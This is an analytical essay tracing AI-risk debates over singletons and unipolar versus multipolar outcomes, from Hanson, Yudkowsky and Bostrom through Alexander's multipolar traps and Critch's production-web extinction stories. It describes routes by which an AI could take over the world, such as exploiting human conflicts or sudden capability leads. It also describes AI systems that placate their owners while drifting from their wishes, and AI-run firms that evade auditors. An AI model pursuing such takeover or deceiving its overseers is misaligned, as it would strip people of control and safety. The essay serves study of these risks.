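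His examples were as varied as Bostrom's: a superintelligence with nanotechnology that nobody else has, a federal world government with its own army, and a galactic operating system that 80% of the population could vote to change. Only the first needs a sudden leap by one project. If AI could not improve itself fast enough, he hoped that uploads might agree to set up a constitutional system like the galactic operating system.

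Yudkowsky wanted a singleton because, to him, "the non-singleton future is the one that is obviously abhorrent". He expected rivals to waste vast resources on defence and burn through the cosmic commons. He also feared that someone might own a star system full of captive minds and torture them where nobody could interfere. He thought preventing this everywhere would require stable rules that hold throughout the future, whether or not a singleton enforces them. Neither he nor Hanson called the alternative to a singleton "multipolar" in this exchange.

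Hanson disagreed more with the definition than with the values. He had been trying to compare AI with familiar technologies by how much each one increases the gap between winners and losers. If "winner take all" now meant that somebody gets the option of becoming a singleton, he wrote, they needed new words for whatever features of the technology might produce that option. Otherwise, using the term would assume the conclusion. The objection is sound, because a technology can make one firm enormously rich without letting it rule anybody, and Yudkowsky's term made it easy to treat the first as implying the second.

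Hanson was less opposed to singletons than Yudkowsky assumed. He agreed it was "not obvious" that people would reject a singleton if they could choose which sort to have, but he feared the war that creating one might require. He said that a project announcing a plan to build an AI and take over the world would sound like an enemy to everyone else, however kind its intentions. Yudkowsky objected that he cooperated with the world whenever he shopped at a supermarket, and that someone fighting a total war ought to stab somebody at some point. Hanson compared the situation to a person about to step on an ant. The person may not think of it as war, but should be careful in case the ant is dangerous.

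### Would a moral code count?

Readers debated what counted as a singleton in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. Russell thought the problem of the torturer's star system had an obvious solution that needed no world ruler. A hundred neighbours could aim star-powered lasers at the torturer and force him to stop. Shulman replied that a widely shared moral code, with some means of spreading and defending itself, was one of Bostrom's own examples of a singleton. He also doubted that the neighbours would intervene, since colonists who spent resources on punishing others would be outcompeted by those who didn't.

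Russell replied that if the word was that broad, "we are already in a singleton", and nobody would object to keeping that feature of today's world. He added that the neighbours might even profit from punishing a criminal if they could divide up the criminal's property.

By Bostrom's definition, Russell was wrong about the present, because no existing moral code can prevent every threat to its own supremacy or coordinate the whole world, as any war between states shows. But he was right that the breadth of the word causes problems in argument. Proving that the future needs a singleton, in a sense that includes neighbours who enforce a common rule, does not show that it needs a single AI in charge.

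Another commenter, Chris, feared absolute power in any form and preferred "contending powers" even if that meant many casualties, because a tyrant would eventually capture a singleton and nobody could then overthrow it. Shulman argued that uncertainty about what is morally right is a reason to lean toward a singleton, since a singleton can dissolve itself if it changes its mind, whereas nobody can recall a wave of colonists. This is a good argument for a singleton that remains willing to reconsider, but it doesn't support one with fixed and mistaken goals.

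### Speed and the number of powers

The speed of an AI's growth mattered to Hanson and Yudkowsky because it determines what everyone else has time to do. Hanson said the crucial claim was that an AI would grow in much less time than rival teams needed to catch up or react. He understood Yudkowsky to mean about a week. Yudkowsky replied that a week seems short only to humans, because a two-gigahertz processor can carry out about 10¹⁵ sequential steps in that time. He added that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years.

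Hanson pointed out that if others noticed such an AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its secret for that long. A slower takeoff would therefore produce the same result only with better secrecy, and the number of powers depends on both the speed of the takeoff and sharing.

| | One project keeps its improvements | Improvements spread |
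|---|---|---|
| **Too fast for others to react** | The project may be able to become a singleton | Many AIs or emulations leave humans behind together |
| **Slow enough for others to react** | Rivals can try to copy, bargain with or attack the leader | Some gain more than others, but nobody rules |

James Miller suggested that Hanson and Yudkowsky might both be right, but about different periods. Perhaps no group would gain control when emulations first appear, as in Hanson's account, even if one did during a later intelligence explosion, as in Yudkowsky's.

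Yudkowsky worried almost as much about the top right of the table, where many unfriendly AIs trade improvements and stay level with one another, as about the top left. Humans could not use those improvements, since nobody can upgrade a brain like a program, and the AIs might agree among themselves to do without us. He told Hanson that arguing that AIs would not outrun one another was much easier than arguing that they would not outrun humanity. Hanson answered that AIs would still need institutions to keep the peace, and could not easily exterminate humans without endangering those institutions. His answer assumes that AIs could not design rules that protected only themselves, as human societies have often done.

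### How the two positions have fared

The debate ended without agreement. On 10 December Hanson wrote that when he looked for the core of Yudkowsky's argument, "there's just not much there". He calculated that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to take over the world, far more than most AI researchers or growth economists would expect in a week. Yudkowsky replied that he expected some years of slow progress, then a rise of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI acquired nanotechnology, and further growth after that.

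Yudkowsky thought Hanson treated future minds as black boxes, much like people but cheaper, and never asked what would happen if someone redesigned their inner workings. By 15 December Hanson had said he approved of people working on plans for a friendly AI. He objected only that those who overestimated this danger would neglect other dangers.

Progress since then has supported each of them on different points. Today's leading AI systems learn from a vast amount of human writing, which is close to what Hanson meant by inheriting human content. Several companies have systems of similar ability, and they learn from one another's methods, hire one another's staff and buy from the same suppliers. No project has yet gone from obscurity to world domination. But Hanson also defended Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and the successful systems learned such knowledge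 instead. Yudkowsky was right that an AI able to do one demanding human job would be able to learn many others. In 2008 he compared a narrow expert in biology to an economy that could make only toasters, and the best systems today are generalists.

Yudkowsky also described in advance an outcome that would count against his view "to some degree". In it, researchers with only a partial understanding of intelligence would use huge amounts of hardware to push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability, while the AI did little to improve itself. He thought this possible but unlikely, and it describes much of the progress since 2008 rather well. He was more confident that researchers could not continue this way past the level of a very smart human without setting off an intelligence explosion. This second prediction is now being tested, because AI systems do some of the research that goes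 into their successors.

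## Superintelligence and its chapter on multipolar scenarios

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for years about whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world, but they never settled on a pair of names for the two outcomes. Bostrom (2014) supplied such a pair in *Superintelligence*, where he asked whether there would be "one superintelligent power or many". He discusses how a single project might take over in chapter 5 and a world in which several powers remain in chapter 11.

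### A lead large enough to rule the world

Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as technology and other strengths that are enough for a project to achieve "complete world domination". In 2005 he had used the narrower term "decisive technological advantage". A project that could take over the world might choose not to, so he treated the founding of a singleton as a further step that needed its own argument.

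Bostrom also distinguished the people who build a system from the people who control it. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. The US government controlled the project and was accountable to an electorate that made up about a tenth of the world's adults.

Bostrom used the speed of the takeoff to make a first estimate of how many projects would reach superintelligence together. A fast takeoff, lasting days or weeks, favours a single winner, while a slow one, lasting decades, leaves room for several. A takeoff of intermediate length could lead to either outcome.

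Followers can normally use a leader's discoveries, which limits its lead. Bostrom compared followers to cyclists, who lose the shelter of the rider in front if they drop too far behind. Similarly, a project that lags too far behind may no longer understand the leader's work well enough to copy it. An AI might also keep secrets better than a human organisation, because its parts need not have grievances or careers. However, Bostrom added in a note that a thief could carry an AI away on a memory device, because it is software.

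To estimate how long a lead might be, Bostrom looked at earlier technologies. China kept silk production secret for more than two thousand years, but gaps have shrunk as knowledge spreads faster. In the Cold War, the second superpower followed the first after about 49 months with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles, and 60 with missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads. He concluded that a lead of a few months to a few years is typical, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

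These cases are a narrow sample because they come from a hardware race between two rich states with large spy services. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be a closer match for AI. Academics discovered two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s. A lead in pure ideas can evidently last for years if the leader keeps it secret.

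### What a six-month lead is worth

The same lead in months can be trivial or enormous, depending on how fast the projects are improving. Suppose that two projects follow the same path, one of them a time *L* behind the other, and that capability doubles in every period *D*. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

*R* = 2^(*L*/*D*)

For a lead of six months, this gives:

| Time for capability to double | Doublings in six months | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
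|---|---|---|
| One month | 6 | 64 times |
| Six months | 1 | 2 times |
| One year | 1/2 | 1.41 times |
| Three years | 1/6 | 1.12 times |

The formula assumes that both projects keep doubling at a constant rate, but Bostrom expected growth to speed up partway through a takeoff. In his example, a project takes a year to get from human level to strong superintelligence. After nine months it reaches the *crossover*, the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than its makers and everyone else do. A rival six months behind is therefore still three months short of the crossover when the leader finishes. The leader may then be able to disable its rival, even though their takeoffs overlapped.

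The formula also leaves out copying. A follower that steals the leader's software or reads its papers does not stay six months behind. The follower also catches up once the leader has gone about as far as physics allows, unless the leader has already stopped it.

The largest omission is the step from capability to power. Members of an online reading group discussed this step in October 2014, in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014). They considered a claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One member, diegocaleiro, thought this figure was too high, because a project might need to overpower only the armies that could stop it, or might grow by stealing what others produce.

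The AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with a modest fraction of the world's output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. By that measure, a project that does 64 times as much as a billion-dollar rival is the size of a large company, far too small to rule the world. Christiano also thought that governments were more likely to seize a rich firm's assets than the firm was to rob the world without serious consequences. He agreed with Bostrom that very rapid progress could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took everyone by surprise, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

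### The American nuclear monopoly

Bostrom's main historical example of how an advantage could lead to a singleton is 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. He thought the country may have had a decisive military advantage then, or been in a position to gain one. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme. It could also have offered to give up its monopoly in return for a stronger United Nations that held the only nuclear weapons and had no vetoes.

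Both ideas had supporters. John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, reportedly favoured a first strike, and for a few years the philosopher Bertrand Russell seems to have wanted to threaten war. In 1946 the US government proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would control uranium mining and nuclear technology. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union, and he rejected the plan.

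Bostrom listed several reasons why people who could take over the world might not do it, and argued that each might fail to restrain an AI. Most people value a second fortune less than their first, so they will not stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. They follow moral rules that forbid some actions, whatever the benefits. They also know that revolutions seldom turn out as the revolutionaries promised. An AI might value each gain as much as the last, follow no such rules, and predict the outcome better.

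Conspirators also have to fear one another. If 60 people out of 100 can seize power and exclude the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can exclude the other 25, and 20 of the 35 can exclude the other 15, so anyone in the original hundred may prefer to keep the existing rules. An AI that is a single agent has no factions to fear. The last reason is the harm done by taking power. A nuclear war of conquest would have been monstrous even for the winner, but a power with a large enough lead might disarm every other country without hurting anyone, or persuade their populations to disarm voluntarily.

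Most of these differences depend on the AI deciding for itself. If a government or company keeps control of its AI, the people in charge still have consciences, limited desires and rivals within their own group. Bostrom acknowledged the internal rivalry but added that such a group might by then have new ways to bind its members to an agreement. People, like AIs, would be more likely to pursue a victory that required very little sacrifice, so his point about sacrifice applies most widely.

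The nuclear case is also weaker than it looks. In the reading group, JoshuaFox suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities and quickly replacing the bombs it used. Lumifer replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that the loss of a few more cities might have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. If Lumifer is right, the United States had no decisive advantage to hold back from using.

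JoshuaFox's other example was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred men. Others answered that the Spaniards had help from disease and many local allies. In a later comment, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that an AI could find allies too. It might advise one side in a war among humans and end up in charge when the war was over. The conquests therefore suggest that a small power can win by exploiting divisions among its opponents, which someone comparing only their strength would miss.

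### The word "unipolar"

Bostrom begins chapter 11 by recalling how menacing a *unipolar outcome* could be, in which a single superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to establish a singleton. He contrasts this with a *multipolar outcome*, a society after the transition to machine intelligence "with multiple competing superintelligent agencies". This passage is the earliest use of "unipolar" found so far in AI risk writing, though there may well be earlier ones in forum discussions from the preceding years.

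Five years before the book, Bostrom (2009) used "multi-polar" but not "unipolar" in a short essay for the website Edge, also called *Superintelligence*. He wrote that the transition might be "abrupt and singular" or "more gradual and multi-polar". "Singular" can describe a single event as well as a single power, so "unipolar" made the contrast clearer.

"Unipolar" is a minor term even in the book. The index has entries for "singleton" and "multipolar scenarios" but none for "unipolar". Near the end of chapter 11, Bostrom describes a unipolar outcome slightly differently, as one in which a singleton arises before or during the first machine intelligence revolution. Under this description, a singleton that forms later, by conquest or agreement, would follow a multipolar outcome. Writers who use "unipolar outcome" and "singleton" as synonyms lose this distinction, which the last third of the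 chapter depends on.

The notes to chapters 5 and 11 cite no theorist of polarity, and the bibliography lists nothing by Kaplan, Deutsch or Waltz. Bostrom drew on histories of the atomic bomb and studies of arms races for chapter 5, and mainly on economics and evolutionary theory for chapter 11. He knew that political scientists had written about what makes states larger or smaller, but said that a review of the relevant work could fill a volume. He therefore used the vocabulary of international relations without adopting its arguments about how many great powers are safest.

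The two labels spread quickly, with some loss of detail. In January 2015, in *Superintelligence 17*, Katja Grace summarised a multipolar scenario as one in which no single agent takes over the world, and LessWrong's glossary defines it the same way. Unlike Bostrom's definition, this one fits the present world, because it does not require anyone to be superintelligent. Grace warned that the small space Bostrom gave to such scenarios probably did not reflect any wider consensus in favour of a singleton. By May, Hanson was using both words in his grant proposal. Within a year of the book's publication, people who disagreed about which outcome was likely were using the same terms for the two outcomes.

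### Horses, wages and capital

Bostrom examined multipolar outcomes because one might happen, and because some people hoped that several AIs would keep one another in check. That would make it less urgent to solve the *control problem*, the problem of making a superintelligence do what its creators want. He thought a multipolar world was in one respect easier to study than a singleton, because competitors have to respond to one another, and economists and game theorists have tools for analysing that.

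Bostrom started from Hanson's scenario of an economy with cheap digital workers, secure property rights and little regulation. He chose it because standard economic theory could be applied to it, and said in a note that it was not necessarily the most likely scenario or the best one. He also took from Hanson the argument that copying digital workers drives wages down to the cost of running a machine.

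Bostrom used the history of horses to show how a worker's fortunes can reverse. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, but cars and tractors later replaced the horses. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s, and many went to meatpackers.

Unlike horses, people can own capital. Owners of capital have long received about 30% of the world's income, and workers the other 70%. If machines did all the work, the owners' share would approach 100% of a much larger total. People with even small savings could become very rich, but many have none. In Denmark and Sweden, about 30% of the population reported debts greater than their assets.

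People can also vote for redistribution. Bostrom calculated that an annual pension of $90,000 for each of seven billion people would cost $630 trillion, ten times what the world then produced. But world output grew about nineteenfold in the twentieth century. Two more centuries at that rate would multiply it by 361 (19 × 19), and the pension would then cost about 3% of output. An intelligence explosion might compress that growth into much less time. The world could then afford the pension, but whoever controlled the machines might not agree to pay it.

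Some paid work might survive. The number of American horses later recovered to nearly ten million because more people could afford to ride for pleasure. Similarly, the newly rich might pay extra for human musicians or craftsmen. Grace, in *Superintelligence 17*, quoted a more hopeful version from the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected that smart machines would always complement some people, and that those people would grow rich and employ many others as what he called personal servants. Cowen's version requires some humans to remain useful to the machines, an assumption Bostrom had dropped.

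### Population growth

Over longer periods, average income depends on population size. Bostrom noted that for most of history populations grew until most people had barely enough to raise two children. Incomes have risen above that level only since the Industrial Revolution. He thought this would not last, because groups that want large families, such as the Hutterites, grow faster than everyone else. Biological reproduction would take generations to bring incomes back down to subsistence, but digital minds could do it almost at once because their population might double in minutes.

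Private property could protect some groups from poverty. Bostrom imagined clans that start with different amounts of wealth and choose their own policies. One clan spends its capital and falls into poverty. Another invests but reproduces without limit, until its members are so poor that its numbers can grow only as fast as its resources. A third has fewer children than it could support, and its members become richer. If a government keeps taking wealth from the third clan to support the children of the others, everyone ends up near subsistence. The argument is uncomfortable because those children did nothing to cause their poverty.

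Even careful human investors might fall behind machines, because a machine can supply both the money and the skill to invest it, and so may earn a higher return. If human wealth doubled every year while machine wealth quadrupled, humans would keep getting richer but own an ever smaller share of the world. As long as property rights held, this seems fairly good for humans, who would gain in absolute terms without having solved the control problem.

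In a note, Bostrom took up a point of Shulman's about how long they would have to hold. If digital society runs a thousand times faster than ours, a person who hopes to live another fifty years needs its institutions to last for 50,000 years of their own history. Suppose that each of those years carries a 0.01% risk of a catastrophe that destroys human property. The chance of avoiding one throughout is

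0.9999^50,000 ≈ 0.7%

Bostrom concluded that humans would need a more stable digital order, perhaps a singleton. This conclusion assumes that the risk stays the same each year, but faster minds might learn to reduce it.

A reader of Grace's guide asked whether settlers could stay ahead of poverty by spreading through space. Another reader answered that the volume settlers can reach grows at most with the cube of time, while a population can grow exponentially. Expansion can therefore delay the return to subsistence but cannot prevent it unless population growth slows.

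### Life in an algorithmic economy

Bostrom expected most humans in such a world to be idle and poor, living on savings or subsidies. Low wages would not bring them back to work, because working could leave them poorer. For example, an hour's labour might pay one cent but make a person eat two cents' worth more food. People might take drugs to slow their metabolism and cut their expenses. In the extreme case, they might survive as minimally conscious brains in vats, saving up to have a robot make a clone of them.

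Bostrom then turned to the digital workers, who might far outnumber humans. He argued that it would make little difference whether they were slaves or free, because a free worker at subsistence has nothing left after paying for necessities, which an owner would otherwise provide. Investors could also copy workers who were happy to give them any surplus.

Employers might run a worker for a single subjective day and then replace it with a rested copy saved that morning. The copy would remember years of training, a good holiday, a night's sleep and a rousing speech. Employers would copy only workers who were not much troubled by the prospect of ending this way. Bostrom compared that end to forgetting a party, much as Hanson had in 1994.

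Bostrom was less confident than Hanson that digital workers would enjoy their lives. In worldwide surveys, most people describe themselves as at least quite happy. But human moods evolved among hunter-gatherers, whereas employers could adjust a digital worker's mood directly. They would choose whichever mood made the worker most productive. This might be joyful eagerness, in which case the emulation economy could be a kind of paradise, or it might be anxious concentration on avoiding mistakes. Bostrom did not predict misery, but he denied that anyone had shown it to be unlikely. Hanson's evidence about productive people today doesn't settle the question, because their employers can't choose their moods.

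Bostrom also expected the emulation era to be brief, since millions of fast emulated researchers would soon develop better kinds of AI. He returned to the "mindless outsourcers" of his 2004 paper and explained in more detail how they might arise. Mental modules that follow common standards would be easier to combine and therefore more useful, which would encourage further standardisation. Emulations that still did everything for themselves would be inefficient by comparison.

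Bostrom called the resulting civilisation, with nobody conscious in it, "a Disneyland without children". He admitted that the process could stall early. A module for mathematics might work only with a particular module for language, and both might have to fit the module that makes decisions. Minds would then have to stay whole, as Hanson assumed they would for as long as his em era lasted. Nobody knew whether modules would be this interdependent, but Bostrom's argument required only that there be no good reason to expect whole minds to win.

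### How several powers could become one

Hanson described a world without a singleton and expected something unknown to follow it. Bostrom asked whether a singleton might follow, and described three ways one could form from several powers.

The first is another leap in technology. Two projects might come through the first transition only a few days apart, with neither able to dominate. But research might then run thousands of times faster. At a thousand times the speed, a doubling time of three years shrinks to about 26 hours. By the formula above, a three-day lead put the leader about 0.2% ahead before the change, but now puts it ahead by a factor of 6.7. A breakthrough, such as emulated researchers inventing a self-improving AI, could then give the leader a decisive advantage.

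Bostrom saw that this effect would disappear if spying and copying sped up by the same amount, because it depends on how fast the second leap is compared with everything else happening at the time. He also thought deterrence might be weaker between digital powers, because an attacker that lost nine-tenths of its population in a counterattack could restore them from backups.

The second way comes from a 2010 paper by Shulman. In 2008 he had imagined a government that deliberately staffed itself with loyal copies. He now argued that competition among emulations would favour such groups even if nobody planned them. He called them *superorganisms*, groups whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for their clan, much as cells do for a body.

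If the law forbids deleting an emulation without its consent, a firm whose workers want to go on living must pay to run them forever, even when their skills are obsolete. A superorganism avoids this expense because its members delete themselves when the group no longer needs them. It can therefore create many variants of a worker, keep the best and adapt quickly when demand changes. If the law allows deletion without consent, the superorganism loses part of this advantage, but it still saves on supervision because its members do not shirk, play office politics or resist being replaced.

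A clan's weakness is that its members may all have the same talents. It could reduce the problem by starting from one very versatile person and training some copies as accountants and others as engineers. It could also recruit from outside, because its members only need to share a goal.

Copying an agent does not guarantee that the copies will share a final goal. If Bob is selfish, he and his copy each care about themselves, so their interests conflict even though they have the same character. Hanson made a similar objection in 2008, predicting that copies would quarrel like twins. To build a superorganism, someone must therefore solve part of the control problem by giving many agents the same final goal, though that goal need not be good or precisely chosen.

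Bostrom concluded that large organisations suffer because their members pursue their own interests, which limits how far they can grow. If their members were perfectly loyal, he argued, firms and states could become much larger. Shulman added that a government could have one loyal copy watching every other resident.

This argument supports fewer and larger powers better than a single one. Two superorganisms of equal size would gain the same advantages, and loyal armies could make each harder to conquer. Bostrom claimed only that such loyalty could make a singleton easier to form, and he accepted that other changes might break up large powers.

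The third way a singleton could form is by treaty. Digital powers would gain a great deal by avoiding wars, sharing out space and slowing down dangerous research, but they would have to check that everyone complied. A lie detector might help, but a leader could order subordinates to cheat, erase the memory of giving the order, and then pass the test without lying. Bostrom suggested that states could let inspectors regularly test their officials for any intention to deceive, provided the inspections began before anyone could prepare such a trick.

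The powers might also need an agency to enforce the treaty, and one strong enough to overrule any of them would in effect be a singleton. The powers could design it together, and since they might already be superintelligent, they would have a better chance than humans of making it trustworthy.

Bargaining could still go wrong. Two people who can earn a dollar together get nothing if each insists on sixty cents. An AI that can make irrevocable commitments might announce that it will accept no less than 99% of the gains, leaving the others to choose between 1% and nothing. If the others have already committed to refusing unfair offers, the two sides will reach no deal and might go to war.

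Bostrom nevertheless saw "no clear reason" why bargaining should long delay an agreement if there was ever going to be one. A singleton might then arise almost immediately. If talks failed, one side might win a war and form a singleton around itself, or the conflict might never end. He treated a multipolar start as possibly temporary because each of these routes could lead away from it, though none was certain to. A treaty would also have to be very broad to create a singleton. If states agreed only to end an arms race and kept their independence in everything else, the world would remain multipolar.

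### Hanson's reply

In July 2014, soon after the book came out, Hanson responded to the argument of chapter 5 in an Overcoming Bias post, *I Still Don't Get Foom*. As in 2008, he accepted that AI could make the economy grow much faster, but he could not see how one small project might go from weaker than a single person to stronger than the world within weeks.

In Hanson's view, "intelligence" is just a name for doing many mental tasks well by using many good mental modules, so a project could not become better at everything by improving a single part. Programmers all over the world already build and combine software modules, and they usually sell their improvements to others. To take over, a project would have to innovate faster than all of them combined, and Hanson asked what would give it such a large advantage.

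Reaching the crossover that Bostrom describes would not by itself give an AI a decisive advantage. A system reaches the crossover when it contributes more to its own improvement than its makers and the outside world do. This comparison leaves out research on other systems, so an AI could pass the crossover, improve itself rapidly for a while, and still make less progress than its competitors combined. Bostrom's case for a decisive advantage therefore also depended on his claims that growth after the crossover would be explosive and that followers would struggle to copy it.

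Hanson's description of intelligence has held up less well than his doubts about a single winner, because developers have improved many abilities at once by training larger general models.

If Hanson was right that no project can pull so far ahead, the second leap in chapter 11 is also unlikely, because it too depends on one project outrunning the rest. His objection does not apply to the other two routes, because superorganisms could grow and merge over many years, and rivals could negotiate a common authority, without any project suddenly pulling far ahead.

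## Multipolar traps, multipolar failure and the polarity problem

In Bostrom's chapter 11, "multipolar" described a world of competing superintelligences. After 2014, writers applied it to rats, companies, AI systems and nuclear states, so they could call the same future multipolar or unipolar depending on what they counted.

### Alexander's multipolar traps

Soon after Bostrom's book came out, the blogger Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, asked who keeps a system going if everybody hates it. His most extreme example is a country with two rules. Everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves electric shocks, and everyone must help to kill anyone who breaks a rule or speaks against one. The citizens would all be better off if they stopped together, but the others will kill anyone who stops alone.

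Most of Alexander's examples involve competition. In one, a few rats reach an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time on art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. One sect then gives up art to search for food, and its members outbreed the rest until no rat makes art, though the survivors are no better fed than before. Alexander called this kind of process a *multipolar trap*. One competitor gains an edge by sacrificing something everyone values, and the others must do the same or disappear, so the edge is lost along with the thing they valued.

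The competitors in Alexander's fourteen examples include prisoners, clothing manufacturers, armies, cancer cells and members of the US Congress. "Multipolar" here means only that two or more parties, however weak, make their own decisions and nobody can hold them all to an agreement. A trap can also form inside a single state, so even a world government could contain one. By Alexander's figures, only 9% of Americans approved of Congress, but 62% of those who knew their own representative's name approved of that person, because representatives please their own voters at the country's expense.

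Alexander thought four things had kept traps from destroying everything people value: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. He expected technology to weaken the first three. For example, a coffee plantation has to treat its workers tolerably while it needs them, but a coffee-picking robot would remove that need. Like Bostrom in 2004, he thought coordination within one country would not be enough. He concluded that humanity's best hope was a "Gardener", a superintelligence with human values that could permanently suppress all competition. His essay uses "multipolar", which Bostrom had used to describe a kind of future, to name a problem that only a singleton can solve.

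Alexander compared the Gardener to an absolute monarch, who stands outside every competition, though he added that with a monarch "you risk Stalin". Readers objected that real monarchs compete constantly, because they must keep their generals and officials loyal. A superintelligence might not depend on anyone's loyalty, which makes the argument stronger for an AI than for a king but also makes a bad ruler more dangerous.

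The essay also assumes too readily that competition will lead to a trap. In another coffee example, plantations find a pesticide that raises their yields and makes their customers ill, and they use it because neither customers nor regulators know. *Moloch Hasn't Won*, a later reply, quotes this passage as one of several "quite gloomy assessments" of how the world must always work. Customers and regulators often find out, and a trap lasts only if competition moves faster than they do. Alexander's case is therefore stronger for very fast AI economies than for coffee.

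Alexander took the name Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children, from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. It has become a common nickname for multipolar traps in writing on AI. The Language Log post *"Moloch's Bargain"?* describes puzzling over the title of an AI paper until the paper's bibliography led to Alexander's essay.

### The production web

On 31 March 2021, Andrew Critch, a mathematician who has worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories about human extinction. He called a scenario "multipolar" if it has several "AI-enabled superpowers" and "unipolar" if it has one, but the actors in his main story are ordinary companies.

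In the story, researchers publish a new method for combining language and planning. Competing firms use it to build software that helps managers, and the managers soon find that the software can do nearly all of their work. Companies that decline to use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in mining, construction, property and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another because they negotiate faster than anyone else. Together with factories that can make almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

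One of these companies then builds software that can do engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced almost all the workers, who leave with generous pensions. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without records to follow. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, so it is hard to show in court that the companies are harming consumers. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just placating them.

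By the time people are sure that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and everybody depends on them. The companies no longer need to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and humanity dies out.

Critch then retold the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces the engineers first and the managers later. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and the stricter countries give way. In a faster version, three networks of self-copying factories divide the Earth among themselves after little more than a year.

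### Robust agent-agnostic processes

The retellings illustrate what Critch called a *robust agent-agnostic process*. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because anyone can walk in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than one member to stay away.

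In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. It rewards whoever automates next, so stopping or correcting one company only leaves room for another. Critch therefore wanted researchers to look for ways to reduce that pressure, through new rules for how companies and AI systems interact, as well as ways to make each system safe. He thought a similarly robust process might also protect people, such as competition among private regulators to find better safety rules.

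His stories about war involve a different process. Two countries each build an AI system to detect attacks, and each promises to annihilate the other if its system detects one. A false alarm then kills everyone. It makes little difference whether a machine launches the weapons or an officer does so on the machine's advice, because the danger comes from each country's policy of deterring threats with threats.

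Critch's definition refers to the number of superpowers, but his explanation hardly depends on the number of actors, since hundreds of companies could produce the same outcome as three. He used "multipolar" mainly to argue that humanity could die out without any one agent taking over the world or even being most to blame. Alexander worried about similar processes but wanted a single ruler to end them, whereas Critch hoped that many parties could learn to bargain better.

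### Would aligned companies let their owners starve?

An AI system is *aligned* if it does what the people it works for want. In the comments, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the systems in Critch's stories are plainly not aligned with their owners. If so, the stories describe the familiar problem of controlling an AI and need no new kind of explanation.

Christiano made the same point, arguing that an aligned company could automate fully, trade with the others and produce as much as any of them, and still give the proceeds to its shareholders. He asked why its AI chief executive would not tell the board what was going wrong. If food and oxygen were running out, he said, it should work as hard to secure them as to build another factory.

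Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. In his example, the chief executive at first checks its decisions with the board. This slows the company down, so the board tells the executive to check less often, even after it warns that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to agree. Christiano answered that a system which keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they want is a textbook case of misalignment.

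They also disagreed about how much competition punishes companies that look after people. Christiano imagined an investor who saves 95% of income in a world where the average is 99%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, the investor's share of it will have fallen by about half. The loss may be smaller. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, the investor's wealth grows by a factor of

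10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900

so the share falls by only about a third. Keeping humans alive should cost a rich economy far less than 4% of its income.

Critch accepted that the long-run loss was tiny but thought the early losses could be larger. He imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group that cares only about efficiency grows too gradually to alarm anybody. The group's companies make that culture stronger, so the other culture has to tolerate a similar group to keep up. This is a plausible way for a small advantage to grow, but it requires leaders on both sides to miss what is happening for a long time.

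Shulman doubted that they would. By his figures, the United States, its main allies and China produced about two-fifths of the world's output, so a few governments could force companies to slow down. Honest AI advisers would also warn those governments' leaders that they were about to die. Critch still estimated at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would race each other to extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a unipolar takeover. Shulman thought that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk in either case.

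A reviewer who asks everyone they mentor to read Critch's post was still unconvinced by its assumption that companies always adopt whatever is most efficient. Large firms can stay inefficient for years, and customers may rebel.

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had written some months earlier. It resembles Critch's story in many ways, but Christiano presented it as a failure of alignment, while Critch had presented his as a failure of coordination. One reader of both thought that each story needed both failures and would be implausible if people could prevent either one. That seems right, because well-aligned systems would warn their owners in time, and owners who could coordinate would not have to put up with badly aligned ones.

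### How many superintelligences?

In their 2023 draft *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein went back to defining "unipolar" and "multipolar" by the number of AI systems. They call an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do. The polarity problem is to find the probability of a unipolar outcome, given that somebody builds at least one general AI that plans strategically and seeks power.

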